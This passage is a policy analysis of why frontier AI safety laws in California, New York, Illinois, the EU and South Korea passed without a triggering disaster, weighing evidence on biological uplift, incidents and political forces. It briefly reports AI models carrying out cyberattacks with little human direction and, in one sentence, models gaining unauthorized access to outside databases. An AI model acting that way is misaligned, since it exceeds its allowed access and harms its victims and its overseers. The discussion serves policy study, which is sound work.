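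The marginal-risk objection is harder to answer. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and older software. A chatbot that recites alarming facts from an encyclopedia adds almost no risk. In 2023, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* called it an open question whether language models taught dangerous subjects any better than search engines did. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) raised a similar point about chemistry, mocking the fear that AI would invent chemical weapons "as if we didn't already have enough of them".

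Bommasani and colleagues agree that marginal risk is the right thing to measure and recommend that policymakers focus on it. The committee's staff replied that a search engine can only point to information, while a frontier model can combine it and guide a user through a task that once required an expert. This is a plausible explanation of how a model could add risk, but it doesn't measure how much risk the model adds.

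SB 53 takes the objection into account by excluding from its definition of catastrophic risk any information from a model that people could find in substantially similar form from a public source other than a foundation model. The exclusion would not cover personal guidance that people couldn't get from such a source.

The third complaint is that interested parties supply the evidence. Developers design many of the tests, run them and decide what to publish. A company may play down a danger to avoid regulation or play it up to make its product look powerful. Some of the executives who signed the Statement on AI Risk were raising money to build the technology it warned about. Independent experts may also go on to work for developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of the California working group, has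 since joined Anthropic. His move shows how closely the people who advise governments on AI are connected to the companies, though it doesn't show that he was biased in 2025.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provided the kind of measurement that the earlier biology claims had lacked, but it was published in February 2026, five months after Newsom signed SB 53. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a physical laboratory on five tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did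 not know who had used AI.

Three of the tasks were the core of the process. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial is a useful check on the evidence from 2025 because its models included OpenAI's o3, which Bommasani and colleagues had cited for outperforming 94 percent of expert virologists on a test. A model can evidently do very well on written questions without enabling a beginner to do the work. Subject specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Their prediction for the AI group was about five times the actual rate.

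The trial can't rule out that AI helped, because only nine people finished the core tasks, too few for a precise comparison. The results are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter of what it would be otherwise, or multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before they failed. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that the benefit was probably modest.

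One of the trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Hong and colleagues say the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

People who worry about biological risk can reply that results like this go out of date quickly, as Hong and colleagues themselves point out. The participants used models from the summer of 2025, newer tools make fewer errors in biology, and novices will get better at using them. The researchers warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

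The reply is fair, but it applies to alarming studies too. The MIT exercise used 2023 chatbots, and the committee's staff were still citing it more than two years later. If people dismiss only the reassuring results as outdated, no experiment could count against the fear. The trial is most valuable as a baseline, because other researchers can repeat it with newer models and see whether the gap between the groups has grown.

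### Laws that are supposed to produce evidence

Bommasani and colleagues thought the existing evidence was inconclusive and recommended rules that would generate more. They cite an index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed in 2024. The average score was 47 percent for risks, 31 percent for what developers did to reduce them, and 15 percent for the effects of their models once in use. A government can't easily judge whether stricter rules are necessary when companies share so little. Brookings similarly describes SB 53 as a way to start with transparency and build the evidence for later regulation.

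Each of the law's main duties should supply a different part of the missing information. Frameworks should show which risks a company tests for, transparency reports should show what it found, and incident reports should show what went wrong afterwards. Whistleblowers can expose what the company left out. If this works, legislators will be able to compare developers' predictions with what happened, and then tighten or relax the law.

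One model for this is aviation, where NASA collects confidential reports of safety problems for the regulator so that the industry can learn from mistakes before they kill anyone. But the three state laws leave out most of the near misses that make such a system informative. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, warn that this high bar for reporting could make it harder for governments to deal with future harms. Singer helped design the approach as a lead writer of the California report. Even a broader duty to report might still miss some incidents, since reactions to vaccines are underreported even where reporting is mandatory.

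California also cannot easily check what companies disclose. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic means of verification. Bommasani and colleagues had drawn much the same lesson from the tobacco industry, writing that transparency alone is insufficient because companies can distort the evidence. They recommended independent checks. Without audits, California will get more evidence from developers but little assurance that it is complete.

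It is also unclear what lawmakers would do with an alarming result. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes early-warning systems in which new evidence of a risk triggers specific safeguards, and some companies have adopted such systems voluntarily. SB 53 has no such trigger, so a developer could disclose that a new model posed a severe risk and still release it, if the developer's own framework allowed that.

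## Had AI really caused no relevant harm before these laws passed?

AI had already harmed people when California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier laws, and legislators knew it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis for the bill's September hearing, lists deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and job losses among the risks that already had "real-world impacts". It puts widespread harm by malicious actors and loss of human control in a separate, "less-established" group. Anyone who says no incident preceded these laws is excluding most AI harm and needs to justify that.

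A sceptic could add that the definitions decide the answer in advance. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires a level of injury or damage that no known AI event had reached when the law passed. If legislators set the threshold above any harm that has occurred so far, their law will look anticipatory whatever prompted it.

The three-part test (timing, kind of harm, citation by lawmakers) avoids this problem because size isn't one of its criteria. Dates and citations are fairly easy to check, but deciding whether an event involved the right kind of harm often takes some argument.

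| Candidate | When | State laws it preceded | Who cited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes, scams and other misuse by people | By early 2024 | All three | SB 53's committee staff; the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor |
| Suicides after long chatbot conversations | 2024 and April 2025 | All three | Wiener, at a hearing on SB 53 |
| Companies' warnings about biological weapons | April and May 2025 | All three | The RAISE Act's Senate sponsor; a witness in Illinois |
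| Cyberattacks reported by developers | August and November 2025 | SB 53 (August only), RAISE as signed, Illinois | Neither SB 53's committee staff nor, in December, the RAISE sponsors |
| Mass shootings by alleged ChatGPT users | April 2025 and February 2026 | Illinois, since the alleged links became public in 2026 | Illinois House sponsor, at the signing |
| Attack on a Mexican water utility | December 2025 to February 2026 | Illinois | Illinois House sponsor, at the signing |
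| Models able to exploit unknown software flaws | First half of 2026 | Illinois | Illinois House sponsor, at the signing |

### Fakes, scams and suicides

The California staff's example of a deepfake was the use of AI to imitate President Biden in phone calls in New Hampshire. State officials had opened a criminal investigation by early February 2024. On the day his bill passed in New York, Senator Gounardes also said that people had misused American models for surveillance in China, for scams run from Cambodia and as part of a "global cybercrime network" (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025).

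All of this happened before the votes, and the New York examples came from the bill's sponsor. But the laws were aimed at a different kind of harm. Apart from weapons, the RAISE Act dealt with serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention, and a scammer who has a chatbot write his messages is still running the scam himself. A scam that a model ran by itself could count, and California's definition expressly includes theft by false pretences.

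The EU's category is looser. The Spanish presidency named massive disinformation as a danger in October 2023, so fake election calls would arguably qualify. But the New Hampshire investigation began only after negotiators reached their deal in December 2023.

The chatbot deaths are harder to dismiss. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a companion chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after discussing his suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT. But Wiener had doubted that SB 53 covered such deaths, and the committee's staff did not mention them. When the staff discussed emotional attachment to chatbots, they worried that a few powerful actors could use it to spread their own messages.

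The deaths may still have helped SB 53 indirectly. Its registered supporters included Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Parents Together Action, which focus mainly on children. But the analysis doesn't show that these groups joined because of the deaths, and the bill did little for the families they represent.

### The California law that did follow deaths

Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots. Senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker had proposed it in January 2025, after Setzer's death. *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Padilla's office, says that Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, campaigned with Padilla and testified at multiple hearings. In August, when Padilla learned of Raine's death, he wrote to every member of the legislature about it.

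SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the bill met opposition at first and gained support after Raine's death. Leaked internal Meta documents showing that the company allowed its chatbots to have "romantic" chats with children also increased support. In a signing statement reproduced by TechInformed, Newsom spoke of "truly horrific and tragic examples of young people harmed by unregulated tech". In his signing message for SB 53, he had discussed an expert report.

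The contents of the two laws differ in the same way. Under SB 243, a chatbot operator must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services, and must report each year on the connection between chatbot use and suicidal thinking. It must keep sexual content from minors and remind them every three hours that they are not talking to a person. These duties clearly correspond to what happened to Setzer and Raine, while SB 53's duties match the recommendations of the governor's working group.

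SB 243 also lets injured users sue, whereas SB 53 leaves enforcement to the attorney general. One plausible reason is that SB 243 had identifiable victims whose families asked lawmakers for a remedy, while no family could testify to a similar loss from the catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses.

SB 243 passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 1 and the Senate by 33 to 3, for a combined total of 92 to 4, compared with 88 to 15 for SB 53. If the deaths made a difference, it was mainly by reducing opposition. But protecting children is popular anyway, and the two bills regulated different products, so the votes alone can't show how much the deaths mattered.

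The families also did not get everything they wanted after the deaths. Raine's parents had urged Newsom to back a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have banned any companion chatbot that could harm a child, Wolffe reported for the Sacramento Bee. Newsom did not sign it and chose the milder bill, much as he had done when there were no victims.

### Hackers with AI models

Cyberattacks are much closer to the harms that the frontier laws address. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. In November, it disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used the same tool against about thirty targets. It said the model carried out most of the operation, and people intervened at a few decision points. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that month that "multiple companies"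 had found their models being used in cyberattacks.

The August report appeared two weeks before the SB 53 hearing, and extortion is one of the crimes in the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. Yet the staff wrote only that malicious actors "can" use AI for cyberattacks, and gave no example of anyone having done so. The November disclosure came too late for SB 53 but five weeks before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The sponsors could have cited it in the New York State Senate release about the signing, but they cited expert reports instead.

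Both attacks may also fail to meet the second condition. The state laws cover a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The August criminal was directing his tool, so that attack probably doesn't qualify. The November campaign is less clear, because a hacker who approves a handful of steps is supervising the model, but that supervision may not be meaningful.

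The attack on a "municipal water and drainage utility" that Representative Didech mentioned at the Illinois signing matches one in Monterrey, Mexico. *AI in the Breach*, the security company Dragos' account of the intrusion, draws on more than 350 files and other traces, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The unknown attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and build the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models for analysis. According to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), the attacker compromised the utility's office systems and tried to break into the systems that run its equipment.

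The Monterrey attack is the best candidate for a triggering incident before any of the five laws. It did real damage and came close to doing worse. SB 1047 had treated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure separately from crimes by models acting with little human oversight, so the attack would fairly clearly have been the kind of harm that bill covered. It probably doesn't meet the narrower definition that Illinois took from SB 53, because people directed it.

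The water utility incident does not seem to have prompted the Illinois bill, although the OECD entry is dated 7 May 2026, four days before Senator Edly-Allen filed the amendment that created the bill. OpenAI had already talked with Illinois senators in April about a common approach by the states, and most of the bill's text came from California. Didech spoke of "the most catastrophic risks" when the House voted, and brought up the water utility only at the signing in July. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Edly-Allen argued lawmakers should not repeat the hands-off approach they had taken to social media.

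### The shootings

Didech did not name the "AI-inspired" mass shooting he mentioned at the signing. He may have meant the attack at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, which killed two people. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1487* records that victims' families and their lawyers alleged in 2026 that the accused had discussed firearms and mass shootings with ChatGPT before the attack. The accused has pleaded not guilty.

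The other possibility is the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Police say an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned the suspect's account in June 2025 without telling the police.

There is a good argument that the Florida case fits the legal definition. The Illinois law, like California's, covers conduct by a model that would be murder if a human had committed it. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT and said that if a person had been giving the advice, "we would be charging them with murder", according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

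The argument is still weak. It relies on a prosecutor's remark at a press conference, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible. The clause also seems meant for models that act on their own, whereas in each shooting a person allegedly planned and carried out the attack. If giving advice were enough, the clause could cover many ordinary crimes in which someone had first asked a chatbot a question.

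### Warnings with no victims yet

Biological weapons are a relevant danger, and lawmakers cited what AI companies had said about them. Gounardes quoted OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. In Illinois, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project testified that three leading companies had reported that their models could give meaningful help in building such a weapon (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). That is a stronger claim than Anthropic's statement in 2025 that it could not rule out the danger. But these findings came from tests. Nobody had built a weapon or come close, so there was no harm or near miss for the laws to respond to.

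The same goes for Mythos, the model that Anthropic held back. Schweikert mentioned it in her report on the Illinois Senate vote, and Didech alluded to it in July. The news about its capability was alarming and may well have made legislators more receptive, but Anthropic prevented an incident by holding the model back.

Ziosi and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed had since become "serious, documented concerns". Their examples are models that exploited previously unknown software flaws and models that gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Those would be much better candidates for relevant harm than a test result. But the year they reviewed includes the Hugging Face intrusion and other events after the Illinois signing, so their conclusion can't be assumed to hold at the time of the May 2026 votes.

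### Which laws were anticipatory?

The claim that there was no triggering incident is strongest for the EU. Nearly everything in the table came after the negotiators had settled the rules on general-purpose models, and in their drafts they justified those rules by what models might become able to do. South Korea's frontier duties are an even simpler case, since the government knew of no model that the duties covered.

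SB 53 also passed without a triggering incident, although supporters had one they could have cited. The extortion case Anthropic had reported was public, recent and close to the bill's subject. The committee's staff didn't use it, which suggests that supporters were relying on the expert report and didn't think they needed an incident.

The evidence from New York is more mixed. Gounardes cited real misuse as one reason for the bill, though the bill mostly didn't address that kind of misuse. That argument was gone by the time legislators rewrote the Act. The findings in the final text, published by the New York State Senate, justify incident reporting as a way to keep watch "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge".

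By the time Illinois's law was signed, AI had already caused relevant harm. Hackers had used frontier companies' models against a city's water utility, as Didech, one of the law's two main sponsors, said at the signing. The other, Edly-Allen, said that day in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats that the law put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Her description fits the text of the law better, and Didech's remarks came too late to explain the votes. But by mid-2026 a sponsor could defend a frontier AI law by citing events that had already happened, which Wiener had been unable to do convincingly ten months earlier.

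## What political forces did the work of a focusing event?

Most of the frontier AI laws passed without a disaster to prompt them, so something else must have persuaded politicians to vote for them. The six main candidates are public attention after ChatGPT's release, organized sponsors with a drafted bill, voluntary promises AI companies had already made, consent from some of the companies, inaction in Washington, and regret over how late governments regulated social media.

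Any of these factors could be used to explain SB 53. A harder test is whether the same factor was also present in four cases where no law passed. Canada's AI bill lapsed, the British government has not introduced the frontier bill it promised, the US Congress has considered many bills without passing one, and Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047.

A factor isn't sufficient to produce a law if it was present in one of these failures, and it isn't necessary if a legislature passed a law without it. But a factor may have been present in all five successes, as the use of email was, and still have contributed nothing.

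### Where no law passed

Canada is the closest match to the EU. Its government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022, so Canadian lawmakers also had a broad AI bill before them when ChatGPT appeared five months later. According to *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Attard-Frost, 2025), AIDA would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, keep records and disclose key information. A parliamentary committee heard 137 witnesses and received 113 written briefs. In November 2023, while EU negotiators were arguing over foundation models, the Canadian government proposed amendments to answer its critics, but the committee still had the bill more than a year later.

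Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued, which ends all pending bills. A committee was still going through the bill clause by clause, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. Attard-Frost, a critic of AIDA, blames its failure on vague drafting, the lack of an independent regulator and a consultation held mostly behind closed doors with selected industry representatives. Timing also mattered, since AIDA lapsed after about two and a half years and the EU needed more than three to pass its AI Act.

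Canada's next attempt, Bill C-34, was narrower. Introduced on 10 June 2026, it would give companies behind AI chatbots a duty to act responsibly (Ridder (2026), in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). On AI safety more broadly, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that the country was "advocating alongside our partners" (Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*).

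Britain got less far. The Labour government elected in 2024 had promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. In autumn 2026 its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A technology lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought this overstated the law, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material mainly risks a lawsuit from the owners.

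In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee confirmed in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Their report lists ten gaps, including mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection, both of which California already had. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a frontier AI law. In October, however, the government had proposed an addition to a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

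In June 2026 US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override some state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026), but none had enough support to pass.

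Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests this could lead to a federal standard. However, the president prefers light regulation and could veto a bill, as *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out. That piece was written for the Cato Institute, a think tank that also favours light regulation.

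### Attention after ChatGPT

ChatGPT gave politicians direct experience of a technology that most had known only from briefings. In Kingdon's terms, it could have both raised AI in the problem stream and shifted the public mood. It was released before all five laws passed, and in the EU it visibly influenced Parliament's draft.

The timing of the other laws doesn't fit well with the idea that ChatGPT opened a policy window, since such windows are supposed to be brief. South Korea's National Assembly voted 25 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Newsom signed SB 53 after 34 months, and Pritzker signed the Illinois law after 43. More plausibly, ChatGPT contributed slowly, by bringing new money and people into AI policy. Some of those people were still working on it years later.

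AI also drew public attention in every country where legislation failed. The Option Space notes that the "ChatGPT moment" produced no binding international agreement, and that the British government's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park ended in a non-binding declaration. Britain also founded its AI Security Institute that year, then under another name, to test advanced models. These were responses to public attention, but they were easier than passing a law. Public attention can put pressure on a government to act without determining what it does, and a summit can be enough to satisfy the demand.

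Nobody can say whether these laws would have passed without ChatGPT, because all of these governments made their decisions after its release.

Public opinion has the same problem. A national majority in favour of AI rules would include people in the 47 states that had passed no such law by July 2026, so it couldn't explain why three did. Support would also have to have grown sharply between September 2024 and September 2025 to explain Newsom's change of course. Poll results also depend heavily on wording. Someone who wants "safety rules" for AI may feel differently if the question mentions slower progress or competition with China, and may not care enough about either answer to change their vote. According to Smith's article on the November 2026 midterms, AI "was rarely the headline issue on the campaign trail". Those elections came well after the last of these laws had passed, so voters'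 demands probably don't explain much of the earlier legislation. Legislators could act without much public pressure, but they could also do nothing without losing many votes.

### Sponsors with a drafted bill

Legislators who handle many other subjects need someone to write the definitions, find witnesses, answer objections and try again the next year if the bill fails. Kingdon calls the people who do this work policy entrepreneurs. In California, Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) described the signing as the end of a "multi-year campaign" by Wiener, the group itself and two other organizations.

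The campaign for SB 53 came before the law and influenced its text, but much the same campaign had failed with SB 1047 a year earlier. Senator Scott Wiener's office named three sponsors of SB 1047, and two of them, Economic Security California Action and Encode, also sponsored SB 53. The third was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. These experienced sponsors got a finished bill through both chambers, but Newsom vetoed it.

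Congress provides even stronger evidence that a draft isn't enough to get a law passed. The Obernolte–Trahan bill would require large developers to publish frameworks that cover catastrophic risk, much as the state laws do. Others have proposed federal testing of advanced models and a compulsory "kill switch", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Members of Congress could also copy any of three state laws, but they have not agreed on which approach to take or whether federal rules should replace the states' own.

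The evidence from Canada better supports a narrower version of this cause, which is that a bill may need allies outside the government more than it needs an early start. AIDA had the government's backing, but many of the groups one would expect to support an AI law testified against it. The Canadian Labour Congress wanted it "reconceived", and Amnesty International thought it did too little for human rights. The Assembly of First Nations warned that a lawsuit was likely because the government had not consulted First Nations while drafting the bill. SB 53 and the EU's rules on general-purpose models, by contrast, both had broad coalitions behind them.

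Every law needs a sponsor and a text, so it is unsurprising to find both behind the laws that passed. The more important finding is that a bill can exist for years without a coalition that wants it to pass, as happened in Canada.

### Promises that could become duties

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organizations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, as well as Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, and Zhipu in China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more had joined by February 2025.

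Each company promised that before the next summit, in France, it would publish a framework for managing severe risks. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how the company would keep risks below them, and describe what it would do if it could not. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the resulting policies and found that they shared a basic design, in which the company tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, and adds security and other safeguards as the model approaches a threshold.

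SB 53 follows this design closely, with two large differences.

| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework on severe risks | Publish a frontier AI framework and follow it |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk |
| Invest in protecting unreleased model weights | Describe how the company protects them |
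| Explain the role of outsiders in assessing risk | Describe the use of third parties in assessing risk |
| Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | No such rule, unless the company puts it in its own framework |
| No specific promise to report safety incidents to a government | Report critical safety incidents to the state |

The most demanding promise the companies made in Seoul never became a legal duty. They had agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not make it safe enough by their own standards. California's law is weaker than the voluntary pledge in this respect, because it only requires a company to describe how it makes such decisions.

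These promises help a bill because companies that already keep them can comply at little extra cost, and because they make it awkward to argue that the duties are unworkable. Supporters used both points. Encode (2025) told legislators that SB 53's main requirement was in line with what companies had already promised, and Senator Scott Wiener's office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* described the bill as a way to turn voluntary commitments into "a level playing field". In New York, Alex Bores told a television interviewer that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law" (TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*). This understated the version his colleagues had passed in June 2025, which also banned some deployments.

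The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act also used Europe's Code of Practice to make their case. After OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others said they would follow the code, Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, argued that companies willing to comply in Europe could hardly call the RAISE Act impossible.

Supporters also argued that companies broke their promises. Bores wrote in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* that developers had failed to meet voluntary commitments and had undercut each other on safety to release products sooner. He blamed competition, which is also why Anthropic wanted SB 53 to bind its rivals.

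Some evidence supported this complaint. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). In 2025, dozens of British lawmakers accused Google of violating its safety commitments (Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*).

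The Seoul commitments were not necessary for a frontier AI law to pass. EU negotiators settled the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit, and the Council gave the Act its final approval on the day the commitments were announced.

They were also not sufficient to produce a law. South Korea passed one seven months after hosting its summit, but Britain still has not, two and a half years after hosting its own. British ministers had the same promises from the same companies to write into law, and had helped to negotiate them.

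In Britain, voluntary cooperation became an argument against legislation. British officials fear that a new regulator could cost the AI Security Institute its early access to American models, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*. Reynolds went further, warning that Britain might lose access to frontier models altogether. The MPs on the business committee drew the opposite conclusion, writing that because the institute relies on goodwill, it has no guarantee of seeing a model before release or of hearing about an incident.

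Both sides have a point. Companies can withdraw voluntary access more easily than they can ignore a statute, so a country that depends on voluntary access risks losing it by legislating. But the more a government fears losing access, the less able it is to act on a bad test result.

### Consent from some of the companies

A nervous governor can take a major developer's support as a sign that the rules are workable and that the industry won't unite against them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois bill. Developer support played a less direct role in New York. Hochul began from California's text, which Anthropic had already endorsed, so she could be fairly sure that at least one leading developer would accept most of it.

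The EU passed its AI Act without developers' consent. Developers who lobbied against its rules won concessions but could not stop the Act. Most leading developers accepted the rules only afterwards, when they signed the Code of Practice.

Partial industry support isn't enough to pass a bill. SB 1047 failed despite some support from Anthropic and Elon Musk. Companies also don't always get what they back. Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted several Californian bills and ballot initiatives, with mixed results.

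The effect of consent is also hard to separate from the effect of the concessions that won it. In California, the same concessions might have satisfied the governor even if Anthropic had stayed silent.

Industry consent probably mattered most where one person could block the bill and worried about how the industry would react. That describes California well, but not the EU.

### Inaction in Washington

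Federal inaction left the states legal room to act, since a federal law could have overridden theirs, and gave Democratic governors someone to blame. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) quotes Hochul as writing, when she agreed to the RAISE Act, that "the federal government doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". Pritzker made a similar case in Illinois.

Governor Gavin Newsom used the contrast earlier and more systematically. On 17 June 2025, the day his expert group published its report, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's spending bill. *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), from Newsom's office, presented the report as California's answer. The group's leaders also had other states in mind, writing that California could "provide a blueprint for well-balanced policies beyond its borders", as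 quoted in GovTech's *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study*.

This shows the factor at work, though the moratorium was closer to an attack on state law than to inaction. The moratorium may have hurried supporters, since a state that waited could lose the chance to legislate. It also made a moderate bill useful to Newsom. Axios describes him as a 2028 presidential contender who presents himself as Trump's opposite on AI, and signing a law supports that image better than a second veto would.

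Federal inaction alone can't explain why some states passed frontier AI laws, because it applied to all fifty states and most passed no such law. The state laws were legally possible only because no federal law overrode them, but legislators were still free to do nothing. Federal inaction also can't explain the laws in the EU and South Korea.

### Regret over social media

Legislators who believe they acted too late on social media may want to regulate AI earlier. On this view, social media companies had grown too large and too well connected to regulate by the time their harms were obvious, so waiting for proof of harm from AI would repeat the mistake. In Kingdon's terms, this lesson is feedback from a policy that governments failed to adopt.

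The comparison appears in the record of at least two laws. Encode's witness made it at the SB 53 hearing, and Senator Edly-Allen made it in Illinois. It also made a dry bill easier to explain, because many parents have opinions about their children's phones and few people have any about training compute. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, praised SB 53 as "a triumph for transparency and trust" in a statement that Wiener's office published.

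Legislators had no victims of a frontier model to point to, but a familiar story about another industry in a sense took the place of a disaster. In that story, the industry promised to behave, regulators waited and children suffered.

The comparison with social media is weaker as an argument for these particular laws. Social media harmed people gradually, through products that millions used every day. A law written for engineered pandemics and models escaping control does little about that kind of harm. Regret over social media fits California's chatbot law, SB 243, much better, and it also fits Canada's C-34. A legislator moved by that regret could reasonably decide to regulate companion chatbots but not frontier models.

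It was also available to everyone. Canada, Britain and Congress had watched the same companies over the same years.

### The causes compared

The first five rows are the laws that passed. "Unclear" means the evidence on that point is too thin to support a yes or no.

| Case | Attention after ChatGPT | Sponsors with a drafted bill | Seoul promises | Consent from some developers | No federal law | Social media cited |
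|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Yes | No, they came later | Little | Not relevant | Unclear |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Not relevant | Unclear |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York | Yes | Yes | Yes | Indirect | Yes | Unclear |
| Illinois | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | Unclear |
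| Canada (lapsed) | Yes | Yes, but few allies | Yes | Unclear | Not relevant | Unclear |
| UK (no frontier bill) | Yes | No government bill | Yes | Unclear | Not relevant | Unclear |
| US Congress (nothing passed) | Yes | Several rival bills | Yes | Some, for a federal standard | Not relevant | Unclear |

None of the six forces was enough by itself. Attention, prepared sponsors, company promises and federal inaction were not enough even together, since all four were present for SB 1047, which did not become law. The first three were also present in Congress, which has not passed a frontier AI law.

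A sponsor with a draft is the only factor that seems to have been necessary everywhere, and almost any law needs one. The American state laws also depended on there being no federal law to override them. The Seoul commitments and company consent made some laws easier to pass, but the EU passed its law without the Seoul commitments and with little company consent. Regret over social media gave supporters a good argument but may have changed few votes.

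In each success, the people who might have blocked the law either accepted its terms or lacked the power to stop it. This separates the successes from the failures more clearly, though the six columns only partly capture it. Newsom got a bill without the parts that had worried him most, and Hochul got one based on California's. South Korea's frontier duties covered no existing model. In Europe, the three governments that objected didn't have the votes to block the law. In Congress, by contrast, a bill must pass both chambers and then needs either the president's signature or two-thirds majorities to override his veto, and Trump has opposed restrictions on AI companies.

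A disaster usually helps a law pass by making it politically risky for the people who could block it to do so. Supporters of the American frontier AI laws had no such disaster and mostly relied on making the laws easy for those people to accept, which also explains why the laws require so little.

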